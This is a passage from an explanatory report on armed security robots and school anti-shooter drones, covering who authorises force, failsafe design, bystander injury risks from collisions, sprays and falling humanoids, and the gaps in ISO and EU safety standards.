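In Central Florida Public Media's *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters*, Marston says the drone first sounds a siren and orders the person to drop the gun and lie down. If they don't surrender, the pilot uses pepper spray. As a last resort, the pilot rams them with the drone at 50 or 60 mph, which Marston compares to being hit with a baseball bat. The details vary between reports. Some mention pepper gel or pepper balls, and The Washington Times also lists flash-bang grenades.

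The company's target is to launch within five seconds of an alert, reach the attacker within 15 and incapacitate them within 60. The flight time is the believable part, because ten seconds at 30 mph covers 134 metres, enough to cross many school buildings.

Finding the attacker may take much longer. In *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026), school safety consultant Michael Dorn says that several teachers often press their alert buttons at once, and the gunman may have moved before anyone works out where he was. The drones can break some windows but can't get through closed doors. Even a drone that arrives in 15 seconds may be too late. The student at Antioch High School fired all ten of his shots in 17 seconds, so a drone called at the first shot would have arrived two seconds before the last.

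#### Which schools have them

Deltona High School, near Orlando in Florida, began using the system in autumn 2026, according to Police1's *Could drones stop a school shooter?*. It is the first school to use it and seems to be the only one where it is confirmed to be live. Central Florida Public Media's *Drones vs. active shooter* (2026) reported that the plan was for 39 drones. They sit in 13 boxes of three, in places such as the auditorium, cafeteria and gym. A company representative told Tampa Bay 28 that the trial wasn't meant to protect the whole school (*Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus*).

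Florida chose two more high schools, Godby in Tallahassee and Boyd Anderson near Fort Lauderdale. Georgia is paying for trials at five schools, and a charter school in Colorado planned to buy its own system, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters*. In October 2026, Police1 reported that at least five participating schools in Florida and Georgia did not yet have operational systems. Boyd Anderson's school district said it had not authorised any specific drone capabilities, including pepper spray.

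Announcements about this programme have tended to be ahead of its actual progress. In November 2025 The Washington Times described a trial of 500 drones at dozens of schools. A few months later, The Texas Tribune's *Photos* reported a total of 25 demonstrations around the country and said the three Florida schools were expected to go live by the end of March.

#### Who decides to use force

The company has given different answers about who can authorise force. The Washington Times reported that only a sworn school officer could do so. By April 2026, DroneXL reported that the pilots reserved the right to act independently, although Marston said the company would defer to the police in most cases. In October, Police1 reported that the company would ask the police for permission but wouldn't wait for it in an emergency.

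Since the company says it will fly only in emergencies, the exception could easily cover every real use. A human would still decide, because a pilot has to fire the spray or steer the drone into someone. But that person may be a private employee in another state, working under a commander. Marston says the commander has at least ten years' experience of hostage rescue, which is valuable but doesn't help if the camera is pointing at the wrong student.

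#### Testing and criticism

Nobody has used the drones in a real shooting. Their public tests are demonstrations and drills, mostly against dummies. In January 2026 police practised with them at a Texas high school during the winter holidays, with actors playing the injured. In Florida, sheriff's deputies have rehearsed with the pilots at Deltona. These exercises can show that the drones fly quickly and that the pilots can talk to the police, but they give little evidence of how the pilots would cope with a corridor full of frightened teenagers.

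Curtis Lavarello, who runs a school safety consultancy, worries that a pilot might target a fleeing student or mistake a police officer for the gunman, especially after a false alarm. Kenneth Trump, another consultant, told Straight Arrow that the plan seems to assume that the suspect is easy to identify and that everyone else has left the hallway. Marston answers that humans fly every drone and that the commander's experience helps them identify the suspect. According to DroneXL, the company accepts that its drones could accidentally injure students. The Washington Times reports that the company's insurance covers up to $5 million for each bystander injured by a flash grenade or pepper round.

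The company also argues that its drones are safer than a school police officer with live ammunition. This is surely true for someone hit by mistake, since pepper in the eyes does less harm than a bullet. If a gunman is killing students, many parents would accept the risk of pepper hitting the wrong person.

A false alarm has no such benefit, and any school with these drones could have one. Most of these schools will probably never need the drones, since Education Week had counted 13 school shootings with deaths or injuries in the United States in 2026 by late May. In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers, dropped a plan for armed school drones after most of its ethics board resigned. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the board feared that the drones would stun innocent students or that hackers would abuse them.

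Florida plans to review violent incidents and response times at the trial schools and to ask people whether they feel safer. Chris Curran, an education researcher at the University of Florida, has discussed with the company a separate evaluation that would collect data from teachers and students. It would be more useful to fill a corridor with volunteers, including a few plain-clothes officers, load the drones with harmless dye and count how many people are hit with dye by mistake.

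### When the connection drops

*Journal of Drone Law Volume 2* (2023) explains that a drone's operator can lose control because the link fails, something breaks on board or the drone flies out of range. Indoors, concrete walls and steel frames can weaken the signal. Robots commonly check for a regular signal from the control station. If none arrives for a set time, they enter a *safe state*, the condition designers choose for a machine when something fails, such as standing still with its weapon disabled.

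Designers have to choose how long the robot waits before stopping when it loses its connection. If the limit is very short, the robot stops at every brief interruption, perhaps just as it is moving between the client and an attacker. But with a limit of half a second, a drone at 50 mph flies 11 metres before it detects the lost connection.

Losing only the video can be more dangerous than losing the whole connection. If the video freezes but commands still get through, the operator may spray the spot where the target was standing three seconds earlier. To prevent this, each command to fire could include the time of the video frame the operator was looking at, and the robot could refuse the command if that frame is too old.

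The right safe state depends on how the robot moves:

- A wheeled robot can usually just stand still. It stays upright without power, and brakes that lock when the power fails will hold it on a slope.
- A legged robot falls over if its motors lose power. It needs enough power to sit or lie down first, and somewhere to do it that isn't on top of a toddler.
- A drone drops. If its motors stop three metres up while it is flying at 50 mph, it takes about 0.8 seconds to reach the floor and travels about 17 metres forward on the way.

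A drone that has lost contact with its pilot should therefore keep its motors running, brake, and then either hover or land slowly. Neither is entirely safe in a crowded corridor. The drone can hover only until its battery runs out, which takes 10 to 15 minutes for Mithril's drones, and it needs an empty patch of floor to land. A school considering these drones should ask whether they hover or land, and see this tested with the connection switched off.

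A wheeled robot can also cause harm by standing still, for example by blocking a fire exit. If the police robot in Lubbock had lost its connection while it was lying on the suspect, stopping would have left him pinned. A robot that can hold a person down needs a way to release them without a signal from its operator.

### Stopping the weapon separately

An emergency stop that only cuts the motors can leave a robot standing in a crowd with its pepper spray still working. One that cuts all power disables the spray but also makes a humanoid fall over or a drone drop, so people may hesitate to press it.

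Two separate controls avoid this. One stops the robot in whatever way is safest for its type, and the other disables the weapon immediately. The spray could have a valve that closes whenever it loses power, on a circuit that the navigation software doesn't control. Anyone who suspects a mistake can then disable the weapon early, while the robot keeps filming or blocking the man's path. Disabling the weapon should also cancel any pending command, to prevent an accident like the second Patriot shooting.

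The operator shouldn't be the only person who can stop the robot, because she may have lost the connection or be looking at the wrong part of the scene. Outside the hotel, the client can see that the running man is holding her phone, so she or a guard should carry a small remote that disables the spray.

It is harder to decide whether strangers should have a stop button too. A red button on the robot's side would let a passer-by stop it from hurting an innocent person, but would also let an attacker switch off the client's protection. The button is clearly worth having on a robot that guards an empty car park, where little is lost if a thief presses it, but the decision is closer for a bodyguard robot.

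Nobody can press a stop button on a drone flying past at 50 mph, so the school's police officer would need a handheld control that grounds the drones or disables their pepper gel. Deltona's officer expects the drones to help him see and hear what is happening, but a live video feed won't protect him if a pilot mistakes him for the gunman.

### A delivery robot inside a police cordon

A robot's safe stop can get in other people's way, as happened in Chandler, Arizona, on 15 June 2026. Police had sent a SWAT team to a house because of a possible weapons incident. A DoorDash delivery robot called Dot drove into the scene and didn't respond when officers told it to turn back (Geo News, 2026). Dot is about five feet tall, weighs 350 pounds and can reach 20 mph, according to *Meet Dot* (Klebanov, 2025).

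DoorDash said that the robot behaved as designed by stopping and waiting safely. *Food Delivery Robot Caught in the Middle of Arizona SWAT Situation* says that the robot kept moving towards the restricted area after the police ordered it back. The two accounts may describe different moments. The robot stayed near the operation, during which officers set off a flash-bang, until a DoorDash technician took it away in a truck. Nobody reported any injuries.

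Stopping is a sensible default for most delivery problems. Here it left a large machine near a possible gunman, and an officer might have had to leave cover to push it away. Moritz, in *DoorDash Food Delivery Robot Refuses to Leave SWAT Scene*, thinks the police could lawfully have disabled the robot but may not have known how to do so safely. Disabling it would also have left it where it was. The officers needed someone at DoorDash who could answer the phone immediately and drive the robot back out.

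## How a robot's force reaches people who were not the target

Even when an operator is right to approve spray against a man outside a hotel, the robot may knock over a child on its way to him, and the spray may drift into a pram. The operator's approval can prevent these injuries only if she has also checked who is nearby.

Security robots have used force so rarely that most of the evidence comes from other sources. Evidence on collisions and falls comes from crash tests and accidents at robot shows. Nearly all the evidence on sprays and projectiles comes from their use by human police officers and guards.

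### How much energy a robot carries

A moving object's kinetic energy is E = ½mv², where *m* is its mass in kilograms, *v* is its speed in metres per second and *E* is in joules. Doubling the speed quadruples the energy, while doubling the mass only doubles it, so a light, fast drone can carry far more energy than a heavy, slow patrol robot.

Not all of this energy goes into the person. If a robot of mass *m* hits someone of mass *M* who is standing still and free to move, the first impact can put at most E × M/(m + M) into deforming either of them. The rest stays as movement, as the robot rolls on and pushes the person along. The last column of the table applies this to a child who weighs 15 kg:

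| Object | Mass | Speed | Energy | Available in the first impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol robot at walking pace | 136 kg | 1.3 m/s | 115 J | 11 J |
| RT-G police ball at top speed | 125 kg | 9.7 m/s | 5,900 J | 630 J |
| School drone at 80 mph | 2.3 kg | 36 m/s | 1,500 J | 1,300 J |
| School drone at 50 mph | 2.3 kg | 22.4 m/s | 580 J | 500 J |
| Baseball at 90 mph | 0.145 kg | 40 m/s | 116 J | 115 J |

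The 1,500 joules is an upper bound. Mithril Defense's chief executive says its school drones would ram people at 50 or 60 mph, and at 60 mph the energy is about 830 joules.

The patrol robot and the baseball carry the same energy, but the baseball can break a cheekbone, while the robot is more likely to push someone over.

Contact area matters as much as energy. A typical pistol bullet carries roughly 500 joules, less than the drone at 50 mph, but it goes through the skin because it hits a spot smaller than a fingertip. A force of 1,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a heavy man, is bearable for a moment if it is spread over a palm-sized panel. The same force applied through a metal corner one centimetre square produces about 100 times the pressure.

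Softness also reduces the average force, which is the energy divided by the distance over which the padding and flesh compress. Stopping 115 joules within one centimetre takes an average of 11,500 newtons, but stopping it over ten centimetres takes 1,150. Britain's Health and Safety Executive also lists how soon a robot detects a collision and how quickly it brakes as factors in a collision, according to *Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices*.

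How badly someone is hurt can depend most on which part of the body is hit. A drone that bruises a man's thigh could blind him if it hit his eye, and a robot's bumper that hits an adult in the shin may hit a toddler in the chest.

### Collisions

In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) drove a wheeled robot into dummies of an adult and a small child. The robot weighed 60 kg alone and 133 kg with a dummy passenger. At 3.1 metres per second, about jogging speed, the child dummy's chest readings implied a 32% chance of serious injury from the lighter robot and 51% from the heavier one. At 1.5 metres per second and below, they found no significant risk of serious injury to the child's head or chest.

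The adult's weak point was the shin. The estimated chance of a fracture was 8% at 1.0 metre per second, 15% at 1.5 and 33% at 3.1. For people over 70, the chance would be nearly twice as high.

When the robot knocked a dummy over, hitting the ground was often worse than the collision itself. In 7 of 14 trials with the child dummy, the fall carried an estimated better-than-even chance of a serious head injury, and driving the robot more slowly barely helped. A dummy can't put out its hands or regain its balance, so these figures are probably too high for a healthy adult. They may be about right for a frail person hit from behind.

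Paez-Granados and Billard found that above 20 kg, a robot's mass hardly affects the risk of head injury. The formula above shows why. Increasing the mass from 60 to 133 kg more than doubles the robot's energy but adds only 12% to what the first impact can transfer to a 15 kg child.

Slowing the robot down reduces the risk of injury most. In a computer model, a child's risk of skull fracture stays below 5% at speeds up to about 1.4 metres per second. The model also predicts that a small child would be concussed at 0.15 metres per second, which is hard to believe because the dummy's head readings were very low even at 1.0. The next best measure is a soft shell. Rubber reduced the head's peak acceleration by up to 82%.

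How hard a robot and a person collide depends on their relative speed. If a child running at three metres per second collides head-on with a robot moving at one metre per second, they meet at four metres per second, which is faster than in any of the tests. A patrol robot should therefore slow down when children are near, even if nobody is in its path yet.

### Crushing

If the child has her back to a wall, she can't be pushed along, so all 115 joules of the patrol robot's energy can go into her. The motors may then keep pressing against her. A robot can also injure someone with its weight alone, as when a K5 ran over a toddler's foot. A robot that comes to rest on a person's chest, as could have happened in Lubbock, may stop them breathing.

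Toddlers, people who have already fallen, and wheelchair users who can't step sideways out of a gap are most at risk. Humanoid robots also have hands and joints that can trap fingers, and they may be very strong. Landymore (2026) reports in *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose* that a whistleblower at the American company Figure AI warned that its robots could crush a human skull.

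A robot that detects contact should back away rather than just stop. Its owner can also choose routes that leave room for a person between the robot and the wall. Safety standards limit contact forces for some robots, but such limits are awkward for a robot whose job includes blocking people.

### Falling and flailing humanoids

A humanoid that loses power or trips can fall on whoever is next to it. Unitree's G1 is 1.3 metres tall and weighs 35 kg, and its H2 is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 70 kg (Ngo, 2025, *China’s Unitree 1.8m humanoid robot knocks out rival bot in boxing bout*). If the centre of mass drops by half the robot's height, the fall releases about 220 joules for the G1 and 620 for the H2.

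The robot may also keep moving as it falls. In footage posted in February 2026, a G1 lost its balance in front of a crowd in China, hit the ground and thrashed its limbs, kicking a man in the nose and leaving him bleeding. He had tried to catch it and appeared to be its operator rather than a spectator. Eren Chen, who shared the video and says he works for another robot company, blamed the G1's training, which he says rewards getting up no matter what. His explanation is plausible because other G1s have thrashed similarly, as Landymore notes, but he is not a neutral expert on a competitor's robot.

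On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot in a clown wig performed a roundhouse kick at an amusement park in Urumqi, Xinjiang, and hit a boy in the stomach. His mother posted a video and said he was not seriously harmed. She complained that staff reacted slowly, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026). The robot was probably a G1, and nobody has established why it kicked him, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* (2026).

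Both robots were performing, and neither was guarding anything. It is unclear whether they were moving autonomously or carrying out an operator's commands.

A worse injury happened while a person was controlling the robot. On 12 November 2025, a kindergarten class visited a science museum in Xiangyang, in central China. An employee with a remote control moved a humanoid towards the children, and it spun round and kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* (2026) reported the museum's statement that the operator "did not properly judge the safe distance". The museum later said the event was a training session and not a scheduled show, according to 聯合新聞網's *看機器人表演竟被一腳踢掉4顆牙！5歲女童吃流質食物逾半年* (2026), but that doesn't explain why children were standing around the robot.

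The company that ran the robot confirmed that Unitree had made it, according to *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) in the news magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊). The magazine found no solid barriers in Xiangyang or Urumqi, or at a shopping mall in Chengdu where a humanoid left its planned path in February 2026. An elderly spectator at the mall tried to get out of the way, collided with the humanoid and fell, according to Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding*.

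A barrier protects bystanders only if it keeps them out of the robot's reach. Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* (2026) reports that a Unitree robot in Shaanxi approached the audience with swinging arms on 21 March 2026 and hit a boy in the face. Asianet Newsable describes what may be the same accident, saying that the robot was inside a cordon when its arm reached a child and that it continued its routine while handlers tried to restrain it.

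A safe distance from a robot is roughly the distance it travels before it stops plus the length of its body when it falls. A G1 that walks at 1.5 metres per second and takes a second to stop needs about 2.8 metres. Spectators can stand that far back, but a bodyguard robot has to stay closer to its client.

*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) collects 126 accidents and hazardous events involving humanoid robots, including 18 falls onto a person, 15 blows from an arm or torso and 10 from a swinging leg. The events came from research papers, company demonstrations and YouTube, so these counts are not injury rates. About 73% of the accidents had at least two overlapping warning signs, such as a slipping foot, within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Because of the delays in remote control, an operator would often react too late, so the robot's own software has to respond to a stumble.

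Research on safer falls has concentrated on protecting the robot. *SafeFall* (2025) describes software that predicts a G1's falls and reduces the damage to its hardware. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) describes a soft covering that cut the area of the robot under very high pressure from 675 to 143 square centimetres. The covering would probably also reduce harm to people, but the experiment did not measure this. Software that protects only the robot could harm people, because falling on a person may damage the robot less than falling on concrete.

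The day after Unitree launched its H2-X bodyguard humanoid, one failed a side flip at a conference in Hangzhou and lost part of a leg (Global Times, *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo*, 2026). Grappling with an attacker is also hard, although standing next to a client is much easier than a side flip.

### Missed shots and ricochets

A launcher that points two degrees off target misses by 35 centimetres at ten metres, enough to pass a man's shoulder and hit the person behind him. Video delay adds to the error. Children are especially exposed because a round aimed at an adult's stomach flies at about the height of a child's head.

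A hard round can also ricochet and hit someone out of sight. On 23 December 2021, Los Angeles police went to a clothes shop where a man was beating people with a bicycle lock. Some callers had wrongly reported gunfire. An officer fired three rifle rounds and killed the man. One bullet ricocheted off the floor, went through a changing-room wall and killed Valentina Orellana-Peralta, a 14-year-old who was hiding there with her mother. The officer could see the man clearly but couldn't see her, and a robot's camera would have missed her too.

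In August 2012, two New York police officers fired 16 shots at an armed murderer outside the Empire State Building. They killed him and wounded nine bystanders, mostly with fragments and ricochets.

Rubber bullets and other impact rounds rarely go through walls, but they can kill. *Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings* (Haar et al., 2017) covers reports of 1,984 injured people, of whom 53 died and 300 were permanently disabled. Doctors are more likely to write up severe injuries, so the true death rate per injury is surely lower than the roughly 3% in these reports.

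The net launchers on some Chinese robots are probably much safer for bystanders, though a net can still make an elderly passer-by fall and hit the kerb. Whatever the projectile, the operator needs to see what is behind the target. The robot can also block the shot when its camera detects anyone there or can't see far enough to check.

### Drifting irritant

Pepper spray irritates the eyes and airways, and its fine mist drifts with the air. A light breeze of two metres per second carries it to a pram four metres downwind in two seconds. Indoors, ventilation can spread it to other rooms, and a drone's rotors may scatter it further.

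Healthy adults usually recover from pepper spray within about an hour. The spray is more dangerous for people with asthma, because it can narrow airways that are already inflamed. A baby can't turn away or say what is wrong. In *Health impacts of chemical irritants used for crowd control* (2017), which covers tear gas as well as pepper spray, Haar and colleagues found reports of 5,131 injured people. Two had died and 58 had permanent disabilities. Irritants therefore look much less deadly than impact rounds, although the same doubts apply to these counts.

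Gel and narrow streams drift less than mist, which is a good reason for Mithril Defense to use gel in school corridors. But they have to hit the face, so the robot must aim better, and a close jet can injure an eye. The harm grows if nobody helps afterwards. A guard who has sprayed the wrong person can fetch water and call an ambulance, but most robots can only call the ambulance.

### Crowds that run away

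A robot could cause the most deaths without touching anyone, by setting off a rush towards an exit. The people at the front can't get through fast enough, those behind keep pushing, and the pressure on people's chests stops them breathing, even if they are still on their feet. Small children, older people and anyone who falls are most at risk.

In February 2003 guards at the E2 nightclub in Chicago used pepper spray to break up a fight. People fled down a staircase, and 21 died in the crush. In October 2022 police fired tear gas at the crowd in a football stadium in Malang, Indonesia, and 135 people died, many of them at the exits.

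No robot has caused anything like this, but robots do frighten people. In March 2026 a humanoid advertising a tutoring centre in Macau startled a woman in her seventies. It never touched her, but she felt unwell and went to hospital, according to Sol's *Robô humanoide atinge menina no rosto na China* (2026). An employee was operating the robot at the time.

An armed robot at a concert or in a school canteen could do far more damage by spraying someone near the only door than by spraying them elsewhere in the room. Its operator should therefore see the exits as well as the target on her screen. In a packed room, the safest choice may be to block the attacker without using spray.

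### Comparing robots with police officers

Human officers often miss when they shoot. Rostker and colleagues (2008), who evaluated the New York police's firearms training for the research institute RAND, found that officers hit with about 18% of their shots in gunfights between 1998 and 2006, so about eight in ten missed. When nobody was shooting back, they hit with about 30%. Donner and Popovich (2019), in *Hitting (or missing) the mark*, found a hit rate of about 35% in Dallas.

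A robot with a steady launcher might be safer, but its hit rate is the wrong measure of that. Most missed bullets injure nobody, and a spray that hits its target can still reach a pram. The hit rate also ignores whether the officer should have fired at all. If a robot sprayed Taki Allen, the boy with the bag of Doritos, in the face, that would count as a hit.

Comparing a robot's pepper spray with an officer's pistol also overstates the robot's safety, since most of the difference comes from the weapon. The fair comparison is with a guard who carries the same spray in a similar place. In *The Effect of Less-Lethal Weapons on Injuries in Police Use-of-Force Events*, MacDonald, Kaminski and Smith (2009) found that pepper spray reduced the odds of injury to suspects by about two thirds. Their figures cover only suspects and officers, so they can't provide a baseline for bystanders.

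A fair comparison of robots and human guards would count injured bystanders per threatening incident and per thousand hours on patrol. It would include false alarms and people an attacker hurts because the robot reacts too late or not at all. If guards use force in 5 out of 100 incidents and robots in 20, robots could injure fewer bystanders per use of force and still injure more in total.

The humanoid accidents became public largely because somebody filmed them, and there is no count of the shows that went well. The public's exposure to these robots is also changing quickly. 中国新闻周刊 cites an estimate that China's robot rental market was worth about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and would exceed 10 billion in 2026, so a rise in the number of injured children could simply result from more shows.

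Estimating how often a robot injures bystanders would take many uses of force. If a robot sprayed people 30 times without injuring a bystander, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 10% (statisticians divide three by the number of trials to get a rough 95% upper limit). Showing that the rate was below 1% would take about 300 uses without an injury. Dye tests with volunteers could provide that many trials much sooner, but they would not measure injuries from a stampede towards the exit, because the volunteers would know that the spray was only dye.

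## What robot safety standards require and what they leave out

It could take hundreds of real uses to find out how often an armed robot injures bystanders. Makers of lawnmowers and factory robots follow safety standards rather than waiting for accidents to show them the risks. These standards are technical rules that experts from industry, government and universities agree on. They are voluntary unless a law, an insurer or a customer requires them.

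Most of the standards that might apply to a security robot come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. They cover wheels, brakes and batteries extensively but contain almost nothing on weapons.

### How a safety standard works

The basic method comes from ISO 12100, or ISO's *Safety of machinery — General principles for design*. A designer lists everything about the machine that could hurt someone, including when people misuse it in predictable ways. She then estimates how bad each injury would be and how likely it is. If the risk is too high, she has to reduce it in a fixed order:

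1. Remove the hazard by design. A patrol robot that could crush a toddler's foot might get lighter, or have a skirt that keeps feet away from the wheels.
2. Guard against what remains, for instance with a bumper that stops the motors when it touches something.
3. Warn people about the rest, in the manual or with a label on the robot.

Warnings come last because they work worst, and toddlers don't read manuals.

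The 2010 edition of ISO 12100 is still current, and ISO plans to publish a replacement in April 2027. More specific standards each apply the same method to one type of machine.

### Does ISO 13482 cover security robots?

ISO 13482 is the closest fit for a security robot. Its current edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), excludes "military or public force application robots", flying robots, and robots that travel faster than 20 km/h. It therefore doesn't cover the school drones. It also wouldn't cover the RT-G police ball, even if a private company bought one, because the ball can roll at 35 km/h.

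The replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was still a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. The certification company Intertek already advertises a webinar on a 2026 edition in its *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*. The draft circulated for comment, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), keeps all three exclusions.

Whether the standard covers private guard robots depends on the phrase "public force", which isn't everyday English. ISO's German summary of the draft uses "zur Ausübung der öffentlichen Gewalt", meaning "for the exercise of state authority". On that reading, the standard excludes a police robot but covers the same model when a shopping centre uses it as a guard. That reading is probably right, although the German is only a translation.

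The 2014 edition is also hard to apply to guard robots because a personal care robot must contribute directly to people's quality of life. In its guidance on the standard, ISO (2019) compares one type, the mobile servant robot, to butlers, waiters, secretaries and receptionists. A bodyguard robot could arguably qualify by protecting its client from attack, but a robot guarding an empty car park would be difficult to include. The draft avoids this problem by also covering robots for professional services.

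Under the same guidance, a robot's category depends on its intended use, and the manufacturer chooses the category when more than one fits. Anyone who changes the software beyond the manufacturer's limits must do a new risk assessment. A security company that adds threat recognition to a delivery robot would have to do this assessment.

The 2024 draft also applies to a robot with several uses if one of them is within its scope. It might therefore apply to a police robot that gives tourists directions, at least while the robot is doing so. It is unclear how this fits with the exclusion.

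Much of the draft would help people near a guard robot. It has clauses on collisions, tipping over, stopping, hacking, and controls pressed by accident. One clause covers "autonomous decisions and actions" and applies the usual order of design, then guarding, then warning.

But the draft doesn't fit weapons well. It defines contact as zero distance between the robot and an object or person, so pepper spray fired from three metres away doesn't count. The nearest heading is "Substances and fluids", listed under emissions alongside noise and extreme temperatures, which suits a leaking battery better than pepper gel deliberately aimed at someone's face.

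A buyer should ask which functions a certificate covers. A company could have its robot's wheels and brakes certified to ISO 13482 and then advertise the robot as certified, even though the certificate doesn't cover the spray it carries.

The North American counterpart is UL 3300, from the safety organisation UL. It covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. A patrol robot that answers visitors' questions could fall into several of these groups, but none clearly covers a robot that sprays people.

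### Factory robots and contact limits

ISO 10218, the main standard for factory robots, does not cover guard robots. Its first part (ISO, 2025) excludes law enforcement and military uses, as well as service robots that the public can get close to. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (ISO, 2025), which covers installing robots at a workplace, also excludes law enforcement.

When ISO published its service robot standard in 2014, it warned that no complete, internationally recognised data existed on pain or injury from impacts. In 2016 it published ISO/TS 15066, a specification for factory robots that work next to people without a fence, which contains the most detailed limits on contact that exist. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes these limits.

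The standards set a maximum force and pressure for each part of the body. A robot may press on an adult's chest with up to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of a 14 kg suitcase, or strike it briefly with up to 280 newtons. The standards require designers to prevent any blow to the face or skull.

A formula that comes with the limits turns them into a speed. It treats the chest as a spring with a stiffness *k* of 25,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 40 kg. For a robot of mass *m*, the highest speed is:

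v = F / √(μk), where μ = 40m / (40 + m)

For a 136 kg patrol robot, the reduced mass μ is 31 kg, and a force limit *F* of 280 newtons gives a maximum speed of 0.32 metres per second, about a quarter of walking pace. At a walking pace of 1.3 metres per second, the same robot would hit an adult's chest with about 1,100 newtons, four times the limit. Padding on the robot would allow it to go faster.

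The limits aim to prevent pain, so a patrol robot at walking pace won't necessarily break ribs. Paez-Granados and Billard's crash tests found little risk of serious injury to a child's head or chest at that speed. The limits are also based on healthy adults of working age. Nobody has agreed on equivalent figures for toddlers or frail people, who are much more common outside a hotel than in a car factory.

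### Robots that walk

ISO's existing standards mostly assume that a machine is safe once it has stopped. A humanoid that loses power falls over, so ISO is writing a separate standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It will cover any robot that has to keep balancing, however many legs, wheels or arms it has.

Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at A3, an American automation trade association, described ISO's planned safety standard for humanoid robots in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. They aim to publish the standard in about May 2028, which she considers fast.

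The draft covers only industrial environments. It would apply to a humanoid that carries boxes in a warehouse, but not to one that performs kung fu at an amusement park or stands next to a client outside a hotel. It would not have directly protected the children whom humanoids have kicked at shows in China. Still, a tested way for a G1 to sit down safely when its battery fails would be as useful in a park as in a warehouse.

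### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, applies from January 2027 and sets safety requirements that manufacturers must meet before they sell a machine. If the EU has listed a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine built to that standard meets the requirements it covers. ISO's draft is a candidate for listing. Manufacturers can show compliance in other ways, but following a listed standard is easier.

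The regulation excludes weapons and machines specially designed for military or police purposes. A robot that only patrols a shopping centre is neither, so the regulation should apply to it. If the robot carries pepper spray, it is less clear whether the whole robot counts as a weapon or only the sprayer does. The second reading is better for bystanders, because the regulation would still cover the rest of the robot, including wheels that can run over someone's foot.

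Two of the regulation's requirements would matter for a guard robot that uses machine learning. An independent body has to assess some safety systems that learn, where a manufacturer could otherwise often vouch for its own product. And software that makes safety decisions must record data on them, which the manufacturer has to keep for a year. (The EU's AI Act has its own duties on human oversight.)

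Both requirements concern safety functions, which protect people from the machine. Software that stops the robot from hitting a pram clearly qualifies, but software that decides whether a running man has a knife may not, because its purpose is to direct force at somebody. The knife-detection software could then get less scrutiny than the software that steers around obstacles, even though it is the most dangerous program on the robot.

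### When the harm is intended

Under all these standards, a machine that hurts someone has failed, but a robot that uses force is supposed to hurt or stop one person without hurting anyone else.

The first step in ISO 12100 is to remove the hazard, so the designer of a security robot with pepper spray should leave out the spray. The American Civil Liberties Union would also support leaving it out. If the designer's employer insists on the spray, the next step is to add safeguards, but a safeguard that protects everyone from the spray also protects an attacker. The robot therefore has to distinguish bystanders from attackers so that the safeguard protects only the bystanders.

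Other dangerous tools don't raise this difficulty. A nail gun can kill, but its designer never wants a nail to hit a person, and can add a tip that must press against the wood before the gun fires.

Electric security fences are a closer comparison to robots that use force, because they are designed to shock intruders. The International Electrotechnical Commission's safety standard for the devices that power them limits each pulse to about 5 joules and requires a pause between pulses, so that anyone who touches the wire can let go. It doesn't require the fence to distinguish intruders from bystanders, such as a child fetching a football.

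A safety standard can allow a robot to harm people intentionally if it keeps the harm mild enough for whoever is affected. This would work for a robot that slowly blocks people's way or shines a bright light at them. It works badly for pepper spray, because a dose that stops a healthy attacker is dangerous for someone with asthma. A bodyguard robot has to use enough force to stop someone with a knife, so the standard would also have to control who gets hit.

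### Performance levels and mistaken identity

Engineers rate safety functions by how rarely they fail. The usual scale, in ISO 13849-1, runs from performance level a, the lowest, to level e, the highest. Each level covers a range of hourly probabilities of a dangerous failure, a fault that stops the function from protecting people.

The designer determines the level a function needs by considering how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid it. A function needs level e if the injury could be permanent, people are nearly always close by, and they can't get out of the way. Level d is common for robots. Mantis Robotics (2026), for example, announced that a testing company had certified its factory arm's safety functions to level d, including those that detect nearby objects and adjust the arm's speed.

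If a guard robot's detector scanned 100 people an hour and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them as armed, it would raise one false alarm every 10 hours on average. An operator who rejected 95% of these alarms would approve one every 200 hours.

| Function | Average time between errors |
|---|---|
| Performance level e | 10 million to 100 million hours |
| Performance level d | 1 million to 10 million hours |
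| Performance level c | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| Performance level b | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| Performance level a | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| Detector and operator | 200 hours |
| Detector alone | 10 hours |

A million hours is 114 years. The detector is wrong 100,000 to a million times as often as a level d function fails. Even with the operator, wrongful approvals are 5,000 to 50,000 times as common as level d failures. Without an operator, the detector could wrongly flag at most one person in 100 million to match even the lower end of level d.

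The 0.1% is an assumption, and some real systems do better per hour. Baltimore County's school cameras each raise about one false alarm every two years (19,000 hours), which would just reach level a. But Omnilert's reviewers had already screened those alerts, and the cameras often film empty corridors, while a robot patrolling a busy street sees far more people.

Performance levels concern faults in the parts of a control system, such as a broken wire, a stuck relay or a failed sensor. Engineers can estimate how often each part fails, install a duplicate, and make the robot stop if the two disagree. Because the scale covers only faults of this kind, it would be wrong to conclude that a better-built detector could reach level d.

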